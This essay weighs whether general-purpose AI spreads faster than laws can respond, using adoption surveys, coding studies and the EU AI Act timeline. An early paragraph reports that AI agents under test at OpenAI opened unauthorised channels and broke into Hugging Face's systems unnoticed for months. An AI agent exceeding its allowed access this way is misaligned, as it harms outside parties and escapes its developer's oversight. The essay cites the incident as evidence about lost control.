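# Can general-purpose AI spread faster than society can respond? The argument about missing firebreaks

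## The argument and the terms it uses

General-purpose AI is AI that can do many different kinds of task. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, since each can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a rash. Firms and public bodies adopt such systems mainly because they expect to get more work done. Some writers argue that the technology can spread through an economy before legislatures, professions and regulators have decided how to limit it, and that nothing now in place would stop the spread or even slow it much. A harmful use would then be widespread and hard to undo by the time there were rules for it. These writers worry that society lacks firebreaks for AI, meaning barriers to its spread like the strips of ground foresters clear to contain a fire.

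Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that organisations rush to adopt AI because they fear losing ground to rivals. They offer two precedents. Steam-age industrialists argued that innovation moved too quickly for rules to keep up, and boilers went on exploding, often fatally, into the early 1900s. Social media companies raced for users, and juries returned landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube only in 2026. Their main contemporary example fits less well. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had opened unauthorised channels in May, and OpenAI noticed only in mid-July. This is good evidence that a developer can lose track of its own systems, but it is little evidence about adoption, because the agents were running in an internal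 evaluation and no customer yet relied on them.

### General-purpose technology, diffusion, reach and depth

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning in the 1990s. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is usable in most sectors, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the sectors that use it.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) shows why the third feature matters by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that turns mechanical energy into electricity. Light bulbs made workplaces more productive as they spread, but the growth stopped once every workplace had them. The dynamo began as a more efficient replacement for the belts that carried power from a steam engine to the machinery, but it also let factory owners lay out production differently,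 which raised productivity further. The paper finds substantial evidence that generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images, is like the dynamo. It also warns that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate into the economy. The label "general-purpose" therefore supports only part of the worry about missing firebreaks. A technology with uses in every sector can do harm in every sector, but its larger effects come only after firms reorganise around it, which is slow.

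Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or sectors after someone has invented it. Some writers use the word more narrowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods and making products from adoption and diffusion. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example in which building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool *en masse* is diffusion. The summary in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also counts changes to laws and norms as part of diffusion. That may be a sensible way to describe how a technology settles in, but it doesn't suit the present question, because diffusion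 that includes changes in the law cannot happen faster than the law changes, and the argument would fail by definition. If diffusion means only the spread of the technology's use, whether it can happen faster than the law changes remains an open question.

AI use can spread in reach, which is how many people or firms use it at all, and in depth, which is how much of their work depends on it. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* draws the same distinction between an extensive margin (how many firms and workers adopt AI) and an intensive margin (how deeply it changes workflows and production). Reach and depth can differ widely. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compared an early estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI with an estimate that it figured in only 0.5% to 3.5% of their work hours. Those numbers are dated, but the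 gap matters because depth affects how easily people can stop using AI. An office that has let its junior staff go and routed its files through a model could not give it up as quickly as one where everyone consults a chatbot now and then.

### What a firebreak is

The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Wildland Fire Terms* defines a firebreak as a natural or constructed barrier that stops or checks fires, or that gives crews a control line to work from. Rangelands Gateway's *Firebreak*, an entry from the Society for Range Management, adds that the barrier must exist before the fire does and may slow the fire without stopping it. Applied to technology, a firebreak is a barrier, set up before harm occurs, that stops or delays the spread of a technology's use or failures from one part of society to another.

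That "or" joins two different things. Suppose a rule forbids hospitals to let a model prescribe drugs until a trial has shown that it does so safely. This rule is a barrier to the spread of use, because it keeps the model from prescribing even if every bank has already adopted it. Now suppose that all hospitals use AI to prescribe, but they buy it from different suppliers and keep enough pharmacists to manage without it for a week. These arrangements are a barrier to the spread of failure, because a fault in one supplier's model affects only that supplier's customers, but they don't limit use. Where many organisations rely on the same model, supplier or component (shared dependence), there is no such barrier and one fault reaches them all.

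The complaint that AI has no firebreaks may refer to barriers to use or barriers to failure. Real fires don't require this distinction because their spread is itself the damage. The spread of AI is not in itself damage, and most adopters get something they want from it. A barrier to use therefore deprives society of whatever good the use would have done, while a barrier to failure costs only the upkeep of spare suppliers and staff. Evidence that one kind of barrier is missing does not show that the other is.

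A firebreak differs from a brake, which slows everything at once, as a general halt to training new models would. It also differs from a guardrail, which limits what one system does. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is a guardrail, and it doesn't affect how many firms use the chatbot or what they use it for. Much of what developers have built so far consists of guardrails. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes safety training, content filters and monitors. It also notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such efforts are voluntary. A country could have all of these measures working well and still have no firebreaks.

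Finally, an emergency response comes after the harm has begun. Firefighters use the term "direct attack" for wetting, smothering or separating fuel that is already burning. An emergency response differs from a firebreak more in timing than in equipment. A crew that scrapes a strip down to bare soil in front of an advancing fire makes much the same thing as a firebreak, but makes it after the fire has started.

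Two details of the foresters' usage are worth keeping. Crews can use a firebreak as a line to work from, so one that only delays a fire is valuable if crews use the delay, but much less so if nobody comes. A firebreak can also be natural, such as a river. Paper records, slow procurement and staff who distrust the new system may be natural firebreaks for AI. Nobody set these up as protection, but they hold back use, and anyone who argues that nothing stands in the way of AI has to account for them.

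### Schneider's grass fire

The fire metaphor has no single author. One of the fuller versions is *The tech industry as a grass fire*, an essay by Nathan Schneider, a media scholar in Colorado, where grass fires are common. The word "firebreak" does not appear in it. In the essay, the fuel is the web of trades and companies that communities have built over many years for their own purposes. This fuel becomes ready to burn when it dries out, as with badly regulated taxis, dull hotels or local professions that have lost their vigour. The spark comes from early adopters, who tinker, though most of what they try never catches fire.

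In Schneider's metaphor, the wind that makes a grass fire dangerous is capital, above all venture capital, which places large sums on risky firms in the hope that a few will spread across the whole economy. Without wind, a grass fire uses up the fuel near it and gives crews time to arrive. With money behind them, start-ups can spread their technology "faster than policy or culture can catch up". If the speed comes from finance, a government might do as much by changing how investors fund new firms as by putting up barriers in one sector after another. This explanation fits a little awkwardly with one that Torreggiani et al. would recognise, in which adopters hurry because they fear their rivals. A hospital or a school board may do so without any venture capitalist involved.

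Schneider's essay ends with regrowth. Ash makes good soil, he writes, and people can rebuild in ways that are harder to burn. He points to open protocols for social media, the unions that formed in steel and oil after the age of the robber barons, the break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly, and the English cooperative movement that followed the Luddites. He expects the same of AI, since models that led the world six months ago are already free to download. This only partly counts against the idea that a technology, once it has spread, is there for good, because regrowth does not undo what came before. In Schneider's own telling, the main street stays empty, and the cooperatives never grew large enough to change the course of capitalism. Free models make users less dependent on any one supplier, but they also make it easier for use to spread, because nobody can recall a copy that someone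 has downloaded.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. General-purpose AI spreads fast, and in many sectors at once.
2. Institutions respond late.
3. Deep adoption is hard to reverse.
4. No existing barrier stops the spread of its use or of its failures.

Therefore harm can become widespread and fixed before limits exist.

The argument depends on two lengths of time. *D* is the time from when a use of AI becomes available to when a sector depends on it so heavily that giving it up would be very disruptive. *R* is the time from the same starting point until effective limits are in force. The worry applies wherever *D* is less than *R*. *D* is short by premise 1, and *R* is long by premise 2. Passing *D* matters because of premise 3, since if people could give up the technology with little disruption, late rules would work nearly as well as early ones. A barrier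 to use lengthens *D*, while a barrier to failure changes neither *D* nor *R* but reduces the damage one fault can do in the meantime.

The argument is incomplete, because fast, irreversible and unregulated adoption of something harmless would be no cause for concern. It must also assume that some of the uses that spread will do serious harm that limits would have prevented, and that people will not recognise the harm in time. Bengio and colleagues give some support for the second assumption. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain capabilities rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed.

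Read literally, the word "can" makes the conclusion a weak claim. It would be true if even one sector came to depend on AI before the rules were in place. People who make the argument plainly mean that this is likely to happen in many sectors, or in a few that matter greatly, so the evidence has to bear on that stronger claim.

All of the numbered premises are empirical, though "fast", "late" and "hard" mean little without a standard of comparison. The premises are also unsettled. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that forecasts of AI's effect on work differ sharply, partly because it is hard to predict how quickly AI will spread and how well firms and workers will adapt.

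Slow growth in depth would refute premise 1, even if reach kept climbing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slow growth, arguing that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades because every stage from invention to diffusion has its own "speed limit". History gives them some support. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. But the same data show diffusion times falling for later technologies, and Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. They also report that uptake is very uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Household adoption measures reach, however, so it cannot settle a dispute about depth,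 which is what makes a technology hard to give up.

Premise 2 would be false if legislatures and regulators regularly had workable limits in force before a use became deep. A single prompt statute would not be enough, nor would one that nobody enforced. Lawyers call the gap between a changing technology and the bodies that oversee it the pacing problem. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, gives a reason to expect it with general-purpose AI: capabilities change faster than the evidence about their risks, and the same system is used across many sectors and workflows, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for it. A regulator that needs five years is too late for a tool that takes hold in two, but not for one that takes twenty, so evidence against premise 1 also weakens premise 2.

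Premise 3 concerns lock-in, the state in which giving up a technology is so difficult or expensive that people keep it even though they would not choose it afresh. The premise would be weakened if organisations that depend on AI could give it up without much loss. For example, a hospital that returned to its old way of working after some years of heavy use, and lost little by doing so, would be evidence against it. Firms that dropped a pilot project are not evidence either way, because a pilot has little depth.

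Premise 4 is the easiest to refute as worded, because it is a universal negative. Any rule that bars untested AI from one kind of work is a counterexample. The version worth discussing is the weaker claim that existing barriers leave many important uses uncovered and that few of these barriers would contain a failure. To refute that, one would have to show that existing rules and ordinary friction hold back the consequential uses, and that the damage stays local when a widely used model fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits also bear on this premise. If they are right, AI faces plenty of natural barriers, and the absence of man-made ones matters less.

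### From "can" to "should"

Even if the premises hold, it does not follow that anyone should slow adoption down. That conclusion also requires the premise that the harm slower adoption would avert outweighs the good it would delay. This premise is partly empirical and partly a matter of values, since it requires a view on how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. Torreggiani and colleagues supply such a premise when they argue that the fear of losing a competitive edge does not justify the risks of rapid adoption unless safeguards keep pace. In their precedents, those who moved first received the benefits while people with little say bore the harm.

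Others reach the same conclusion through the precautionary principle. In the newspaper article *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, Kyler (2026), who directs an environmental group in Georgia, takes the principle from the 1998 Wingspread declaration. Under it, people should take precautions against a threatened harm even before science has established cause and effect, and those who propose the activity bear the burden of proof. The principle was made for cases like a chemical plant, with one proponent and one activity. General-purpose AI has millions of adopters who use it for different things, so it is unclear who would have to prove what. As Kyler states it, the principle also doesn't include a way to count the losses from waiting, which may include the kind of harm to health it is meant to prevent. Xavier is more cautious, arguing that public bodies cannot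 wait for definitive proof of every risk, but that speculative claims do not justify broad restrictions, so these bodies should decide in advance what conditions would trigger stricter controls.

Slower adoption could close the gap between *D* and *R* by lengthening *D*, but a government could instead shorten *R* by hiring staff who understand the technology or by writing rules that take effect when a measured threshold is crossed. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and they argue that drastic interventions would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A reader can accept every numbered premise and still agree with them about the remedy.

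## How fast and how deeply AI is being adopted

Premise 1 is that general-purpose AI spreads fast and in many sectors at once. Most available figures measure how widely AI is used, and most of the detailed ones come from the United States.

### How many people use it

The Real-Time Population Survey was the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use both at work and at home. Each quarter, about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, then say whether they use it for their job and whether they use it outside work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reported that 62% of adults in the survey used it at work, outside work or both in May 2026. Among workers, 45% used it for their job. That share was about 31% in November 2024 and 41% a year later, according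 to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note.

The participants belong to a commercial panel whose members are paid a small amount to answer surveys, and they may be keener on software than most people. An earlier comparison suggests that this makes little difference. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compared its results with a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and so reached people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, and the paper found 29% later that year.

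Pew surveyed 5,119 adults of all ages in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them used chatbots and about a quarter did so every day. The total is lower than 62% partly because Pew included retired people, and roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Use of ChatGPT alone rose from 34% of adults to 44% in a year, though Pew changed the question in between. Growth may slow, since about seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within twelve months, and most non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots.

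The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks surveys of AI adoption and last updated its monitor in November 2026. Its headline figure is also 62%, but this comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. The monitor also shows that nearly 90% of users use the tools every week, but only about a quarter use them every day.

Companies' own counts are global and much larger. ChatGPT had over 300 million weekly users in December 2024. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI gave a figure of 1.2 billion for all its products in September 2026, and PPC Land reported a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people must be in both counts. The newest products are personal agents, which can browse, send email and buy things on a user's behalf. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive said in October 2026 that over 10 million people in the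 US and Canada had set up its agent, Muse, within about six weeks. We can learn little from that number about how much people let the agent do, but someone who connects it to their email has already given AI more access than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

High use of AI is poor evidence that the public consents to its pace. About two-thirds of the adults in Pew's survey thought AI was advancing too fast, and 2% thought it too slow. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do and are also more likely to expect it to harm society. Pew's question about pace covered AI's advance in general, so the answers do not show that adoption is too fast.

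### Why the surveys disagree

American surveys taken within about six months of one another put AI use at work anywhere from 18% to 78%. Allen compared three of them. Two more come from Gallup, reported in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), and from the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share | Reported by |
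|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey, December 2025 | Firms, each counting once | AI in any business function | 18% | Allen |
| Pew, February 2026 | Employed adults | Chatbots for tasks at work | 38% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Real-Time Population Survey, May 2026 | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI "for your job" | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Gallup, early 2026 | 23,717 employed adults | AI at least a few times a year | 50% | The Common Sense |
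| Census Bureau household survey, March 2026 | Workers | AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks | 55% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives, weighted by their firms' staff | The firm uses AI | 78% | Allen |

The widest gap arises because the first row counts firms and the last row counts the people who work at them. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and they employ about 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56%. If one department of a large company uses AI, the company counts as a single firm in the first row, but its whole workforce is counted in the last. The 78% is therefore the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI, and Allen treats it as an upper bound on access to the tools.

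Measured adoption also depends on how a survey defines use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to any business function, reported use in manufacturing rose by 159%, although actual use had not changed. Gallup's 50% includes people who use AI a few times a year. Only 28% of respondents used it a few times a week or more, including 13% who used it daily.

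Surveys disagree on whether AI use at work is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey show it still rising, while a survey by Hartley and others shows a fall. Executives surveyed in seven countries between May and July 2026 expected little further spread among firms. On net, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years.

### Years since launch

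The claim that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies rests largely on one comparison. Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the adoption of personal computers, the internet and generative AI by the number of years since each one's first mass-market product. They counted from the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. After two years, 39% of working-age adults used generative AI. Internet use was 20% after two years, and PC use was 20% after three.

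AI's lead over the PC comes almost entirely from outside work, where adoption was 34% for AI and 5% for the PC. At work, AI after two years (27%) was about level with the PC after three (25%). The starting dates are also debatable. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale, would make the PC's adoption look even slower, and the economists relied partly on ChatGPT's answers to choose their dates.

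A bigger difficulty with comparing AI to the PC and the internet is that most of the expensive infrastructure was in place before AI adoption began to be measured. Early PC users had to buy a costly machine, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. By 2022 about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, and ChatGPT was a free web page. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) makes the same point about an elite college where 80% of students took up AI within two years, since they already had the devices and it cost them nothing. Anthropic (2025), the developer of Claude, also credits existing digital infrastructure for the speed. A fairer comparison would be with another free product that ran on machines people already owned, such as a search engine.

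So the comparison is too favourable to AI if one reads it as a measure of how much people value or rely on the technology. A firm that put computers on desks in 1984 had paid for them and meant to use them, whereas a worker who tried a chatbot in 2024 may have made no such commitment. Bick and colleagues warn that similar adoption rates at work need not mean similar benefits. But for premise 1, the low price of entry is a real cause of AI's speed and can't be adjusted out of the comparison. The price of hardware was a natural firebreak for the PC, and that firebreak had largely gone before generative AI arrived.

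### How much of the work

The Real-Time Population Survey also asks people who used AI at work in the past week how many days they used it and for roughly how long. Its economists use the answers to estimate the share of all work hours that involve AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts that share at 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% about a year and a half earlier. The estimate is loose because respondents choose from bands as wide as one to four hours a day. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) gives only a range for 2025, from 2.0% to 8.1%.

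Users also estimate how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the time saved equaled 1.4% of the work hours of all workers, including those who do not use AI, at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The percentage hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2026.

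Most of the growth in AI-assisted hours comes from new users. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users also use AI more than before, but Bick and colleagues found that the average time each user spent using AI at work had stayed flat since late 2024. Both can be right if new users spend less time using AI and so lower the average.

Firms show a similar pattern. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. But in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives most often reported using AI themselves for up to an hour a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that adoption among American firms was "widespread but shallow" and that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives perceived.

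Bick and colleagues use the same phrase for workers. In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers use generative AI. Yet the share of workers using it for a given task exceeds half in fewer than 3% of tasks, and is highest, at 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody in the sample used it to drive trucks or to collect biological specimens from patients. Adoption also lags in some office jobs. Ratings of what AI could help with imply that 54% of receptionists should be using it, but 8% do. The economists suggest that such workers may have modest technical skills or face rules on compliance and private data.

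Some evidence suggests that use will deepen even if the models stay as they are. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in who uses AI for what, while the task and the worker together explain 44%. Workers who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than recent starters, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. Early starters may be keener, so Bick and colleagues also compared workers in the same broad occupation whose other tasks suited AI to different degrees. When the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI rose by ten percentage points, the chance of using it for the task in question rose by about 5.5 points. They infer that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, after which people apply it to the rest of their work.

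Hours and task counts are an imperfect measure of how much people depend on AI. A programmer may spend five minutes instructing an agent that then works alone all afternoon, and the survey would record only the five minutes. It also misses AI built into other software when people don't recognise it as AI. A hospital could come to depend on a model for one essential step, such as sorting urgent referrals, even if its staff spent very little of their time using AI. The 6.3% figure therefore probably understates how deeply AI has been adopted, but nobody has measured by how much.

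### What happened to programmers

Programming is a good place to look for deep use, since 81% of computer programmers in the American survey use generative AI at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer, the packages of changed code submitted for checking, had nearly doubled in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Little of the gain came with the announcement itself, and most of it built up as individual developers used the tools more. The added pull requests were larger, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of the tools from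 the enthusiasm of those who adopted them.

Code review changed as much as code writing. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that share doesn't include faults that nobody noticed.

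In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared the coding activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before and after they took up each generation of AI coding tools. Autocomplete raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases to the public rose much less. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, while Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

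They explain the gap by the human steps that remain between writing code and releasing it. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. A simple formula shows how strict a limit that is. Let *A* be AI effort and *H* human effort, give them equal weight for the sake of illustration, and start both at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 makes output

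*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Raising *A* without limit raises output by only 26% in total, because the human part does not change. But this limit holds only while people do the human part, and the company that He and colleagues studied had begun to hand that part over to AI too.

### Speed limits and the time they give

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the fullest argument that society has time to respond. They argue that every stage from invention to diffusion has a speed limit, so a breakthrough in one stage doesn't speed up the next by much.

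Narayanan's slides list what holds each stage back. Researchers who invent methods tend to crowd around the same ideas. Product makers face a gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. A model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. Products also improve through use, so slow adoption slows innovation. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which took decades. Then people have to learn the product, and risky uses have to wait for evidence of safety. Finally, organisations, laws and norms have to change. If the large effects have to wait for all these steps, institutions have time to adapt.

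Narayanan cites a radiology forecast that ignored all this. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he does not think the expected growth is due to radiologists having an ability that AI lacks.

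AI agents may remove some of these limits themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats the speed of diffusion as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree, and describes the view that advanced AI could solve its own deployment problems. People need less time to learn to use an agent that takes instructions in plain English, and an agent that can write the code linking it to a firm's old databases does part of the reorganising. Agents can do less about licensing laws or patients' preference for human doctors.

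*Grounded Scaling* (2026) accepts that institutions adopt AI slowly and disputes only that progress will be smooth. It argues that agents improve little until software can reliably verify their work, after which the gains compound. The paper says that a smooth rise in agents' success, with no bend in the curve, would count against this argument. If the paper is right, adoption in a sector could look safely slow for years and then move quickly, which would be a problem for anyone who plans to regulate only once deep adoption is visible.

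The 2026 figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor for the economy as a whole. Since Narayanan's early comparison of 40% of adults with at most 3.5% of work hours, the figures have risen to 62% and about 6%, and the gap between them is still wide. Demirer and colleagues found the human bottlenecks that the theory predicts, and Bick and colleagues found a learning cost. Expert opinion also allows for a long delay. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. (The second date had moved 48 years closer since the previous survey, so it deserves little weight as a date.)

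Programming fits the reply better. At the company in He and colleagues' study, code review was the kind of organisational limit that should have slowed adoption for a long time. It stopped being a limit within ten months, partly because software took over the reviewing. Nothing in the study suggests that reviewers found a way to check twice as much code with the same care. If other sectors remove their limits in the same way, those limits will delay adoption for less time than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and some checks will be lost. Software may be unusual, however, because programmers can test code in seconds, need no licence, and like new tools.

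Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also doesn't fully answer the argument about firebreaks, because evidence that AI's economic effects are slow does not show that dependence on it is growing slowly. Narayanan predicts that generative AI will come to mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now, and he points out that the internet had only a small effect on productivity. Yet hardly any office could work without the internet today, so a technology can become indispensable while productivity figures barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor also present their forecast as a median outcome, without probabilities, so someone who accepts it may still worry about the faster cases.

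### The speed premise 1 needs

*D* is the time a sector takes to become heavily dependent on a use of AI, so the speed at which AI reaches people is not enough to establish premise 1. But some harms require only that many people use it. Less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, about one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support, and others ask them for medical advice. Bad answers could hurt many of these people even if no institution depends on the chatbots.

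The figures also clearly show the breadth that the premise claims, since over a fifth of workers use AI in four out of five occupations. They don't clearly show fast growth in depth across many sectors. If AI-assisted hours keep growing at the percentage rate seen since late 2024, they will reach a quarter of all work hours in about five years. If their share grows by the same number of percentage points each year, it will take about thirteen years. Two years of data are too few to distinguish these paths, and neither path allows for a threshold of the kind that *Grounded Scaling* describes.

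Software is the only sector with good evidence that depth can grow fast, and the ten-month figure comes from one company whose management had ordered the change. This evidence supports a narrower premise, that AI can become part of a sector's routine within a year or so where its output is easy to test and nobody needs permission to use it. Generative AI already has similar reach in other occupations, including personal financial advisers, 80% of whom use it at work. However, nobody has yet studied those occupations as closely as programming.

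## Why laws and institutions respond late

Premise 2 is that institutions respond late. Laws nearly always come after the technology they govern, so a lag by itself doesn't establish the premise. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, treats some lag as normal and reserves the term "pacing problem" for an unreasonably long one. In the firebreak argument, a limit is late if it takes effect after a sector has come to depend heavily on the use it restricts, that is, if *R* is longer than *D*.

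The legal scholar Gary Marchant described the pacing problem in 2011, with robotics and biotechnology among his examples. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applies his argument to the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the draft was under negotiation, and in the final weeks of the talks negotiators disagreed over how to treat the most capable models.

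### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a reason why lawmakers might respond late however hard they work. When a technology is new, changing its course is easy because few people have built anything around it, but nobody knows which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, firms and households have come to rely on the technology, and changing it is difficult.

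This tendency has exceptions. If a harm becomes clear while few people depend on the technology, lawmakers have a period when they know enough to act and can still do so easily. They can lengthen that period by learning of harms earlier, for example through trials or compulsory incident reporting, or by keeping the technology easy to change. Collingridge preferred the second approach because he doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well.

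Regulators also have good reasons to wait. Margan explains that they traditionally expect a rule to stand unchanged once published, so they want to understand a technology fully first. Some inventions never catch on, and regulating them is wasted work. Waiting makes sense when a technology settles into a stable form, but general-purpose AI keeps changing, so a regulator who waits for it to mature may wait indefinitely.

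### Where the time goes

Before laws and institutions can respond to a harm, someone has to notice it. Xavier observes that AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and non-consensual imagery are already happening, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Press reports can give early warning, but coverage varies a good deal by topic.

Then someone has to show that AI caused the harm, which is harder for a technology with many uses. If firms hire fewer graduates in the same year that they adopt AI and interest rates rise, economists may need several more years of data to separate the two causes.

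Next, regulators must agree on a rule. Margan describes the usual American procedure, in which a regulator spends months or years on a draft, invites public comment, revises the draft and then publishes the final rule. When a technology is used across several industries, agencies must also decide which of them is responsible. Some companies, such as Uber, have exploited the delay by growing quickly in a legal grey area until they were too big to ban, then getting their customers to lobby for them.

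Once there is a rule, standards bodies need time to work out what compliance means in technical detail, and firms need time to comply. Finally, an authority has to enforce the rule, which takes money and staff who understand the technology.

These steps can overlap, and a legislature can skip the first two by acting on a forecast. The EU did this in 2021, but its draft AI Act had no provisions for general-purpose AI, the technology that came to matter most.

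### An illustration with assumed numbers

How much a delay matters depends on how fast adoption is. Suppose adoption of some use of AI follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. Let *T* be the number of years adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90%, and let *r* be the number of years from when it reaches 10% until a rule takes effect.

On a logistic curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same percentage every year. That ratio is 1/9 when adoption is 10% and 9 when it is 90%, so it multiplies by 81 in *T* years. When the rule takes effect, the ratio is

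*q* = (1/9) × 81^(*r*/*T*)

and the share of adopters is *q*/(1 + *q*).

Suppose the rule takes four years. If the climb takes ten years, *q* is about 0.64 and adoption is at 39% when the rule is ready. If the climb takes four years, *q* is 9 and adoption is already at 90%. Lawmakers work equally fast in both cases, but with the faster climb they are regulating nearly everyone rather than a growing minority.

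Only the ratio of *r* to *T* matters in this model, so a rule that takes half as long as the climb always arrives when adoption is at 50%. Starting earlier helps a great deal. With the four-year climb, lawmakers who begin when adoption is at 1% and still take four years will finish when it is at 45% instead of 90%.

The model tracks how widely a technology is used, but not how deeply. It also treats *r* as fixed, but adopters who like the technology may lobby against the rule and lengthen *r*, or wide use may expose the harm sooner and shorten it.

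### The European timetable

The AI Act bans a few practices, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" uses, including many in employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

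| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk uses in areas such as employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
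| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

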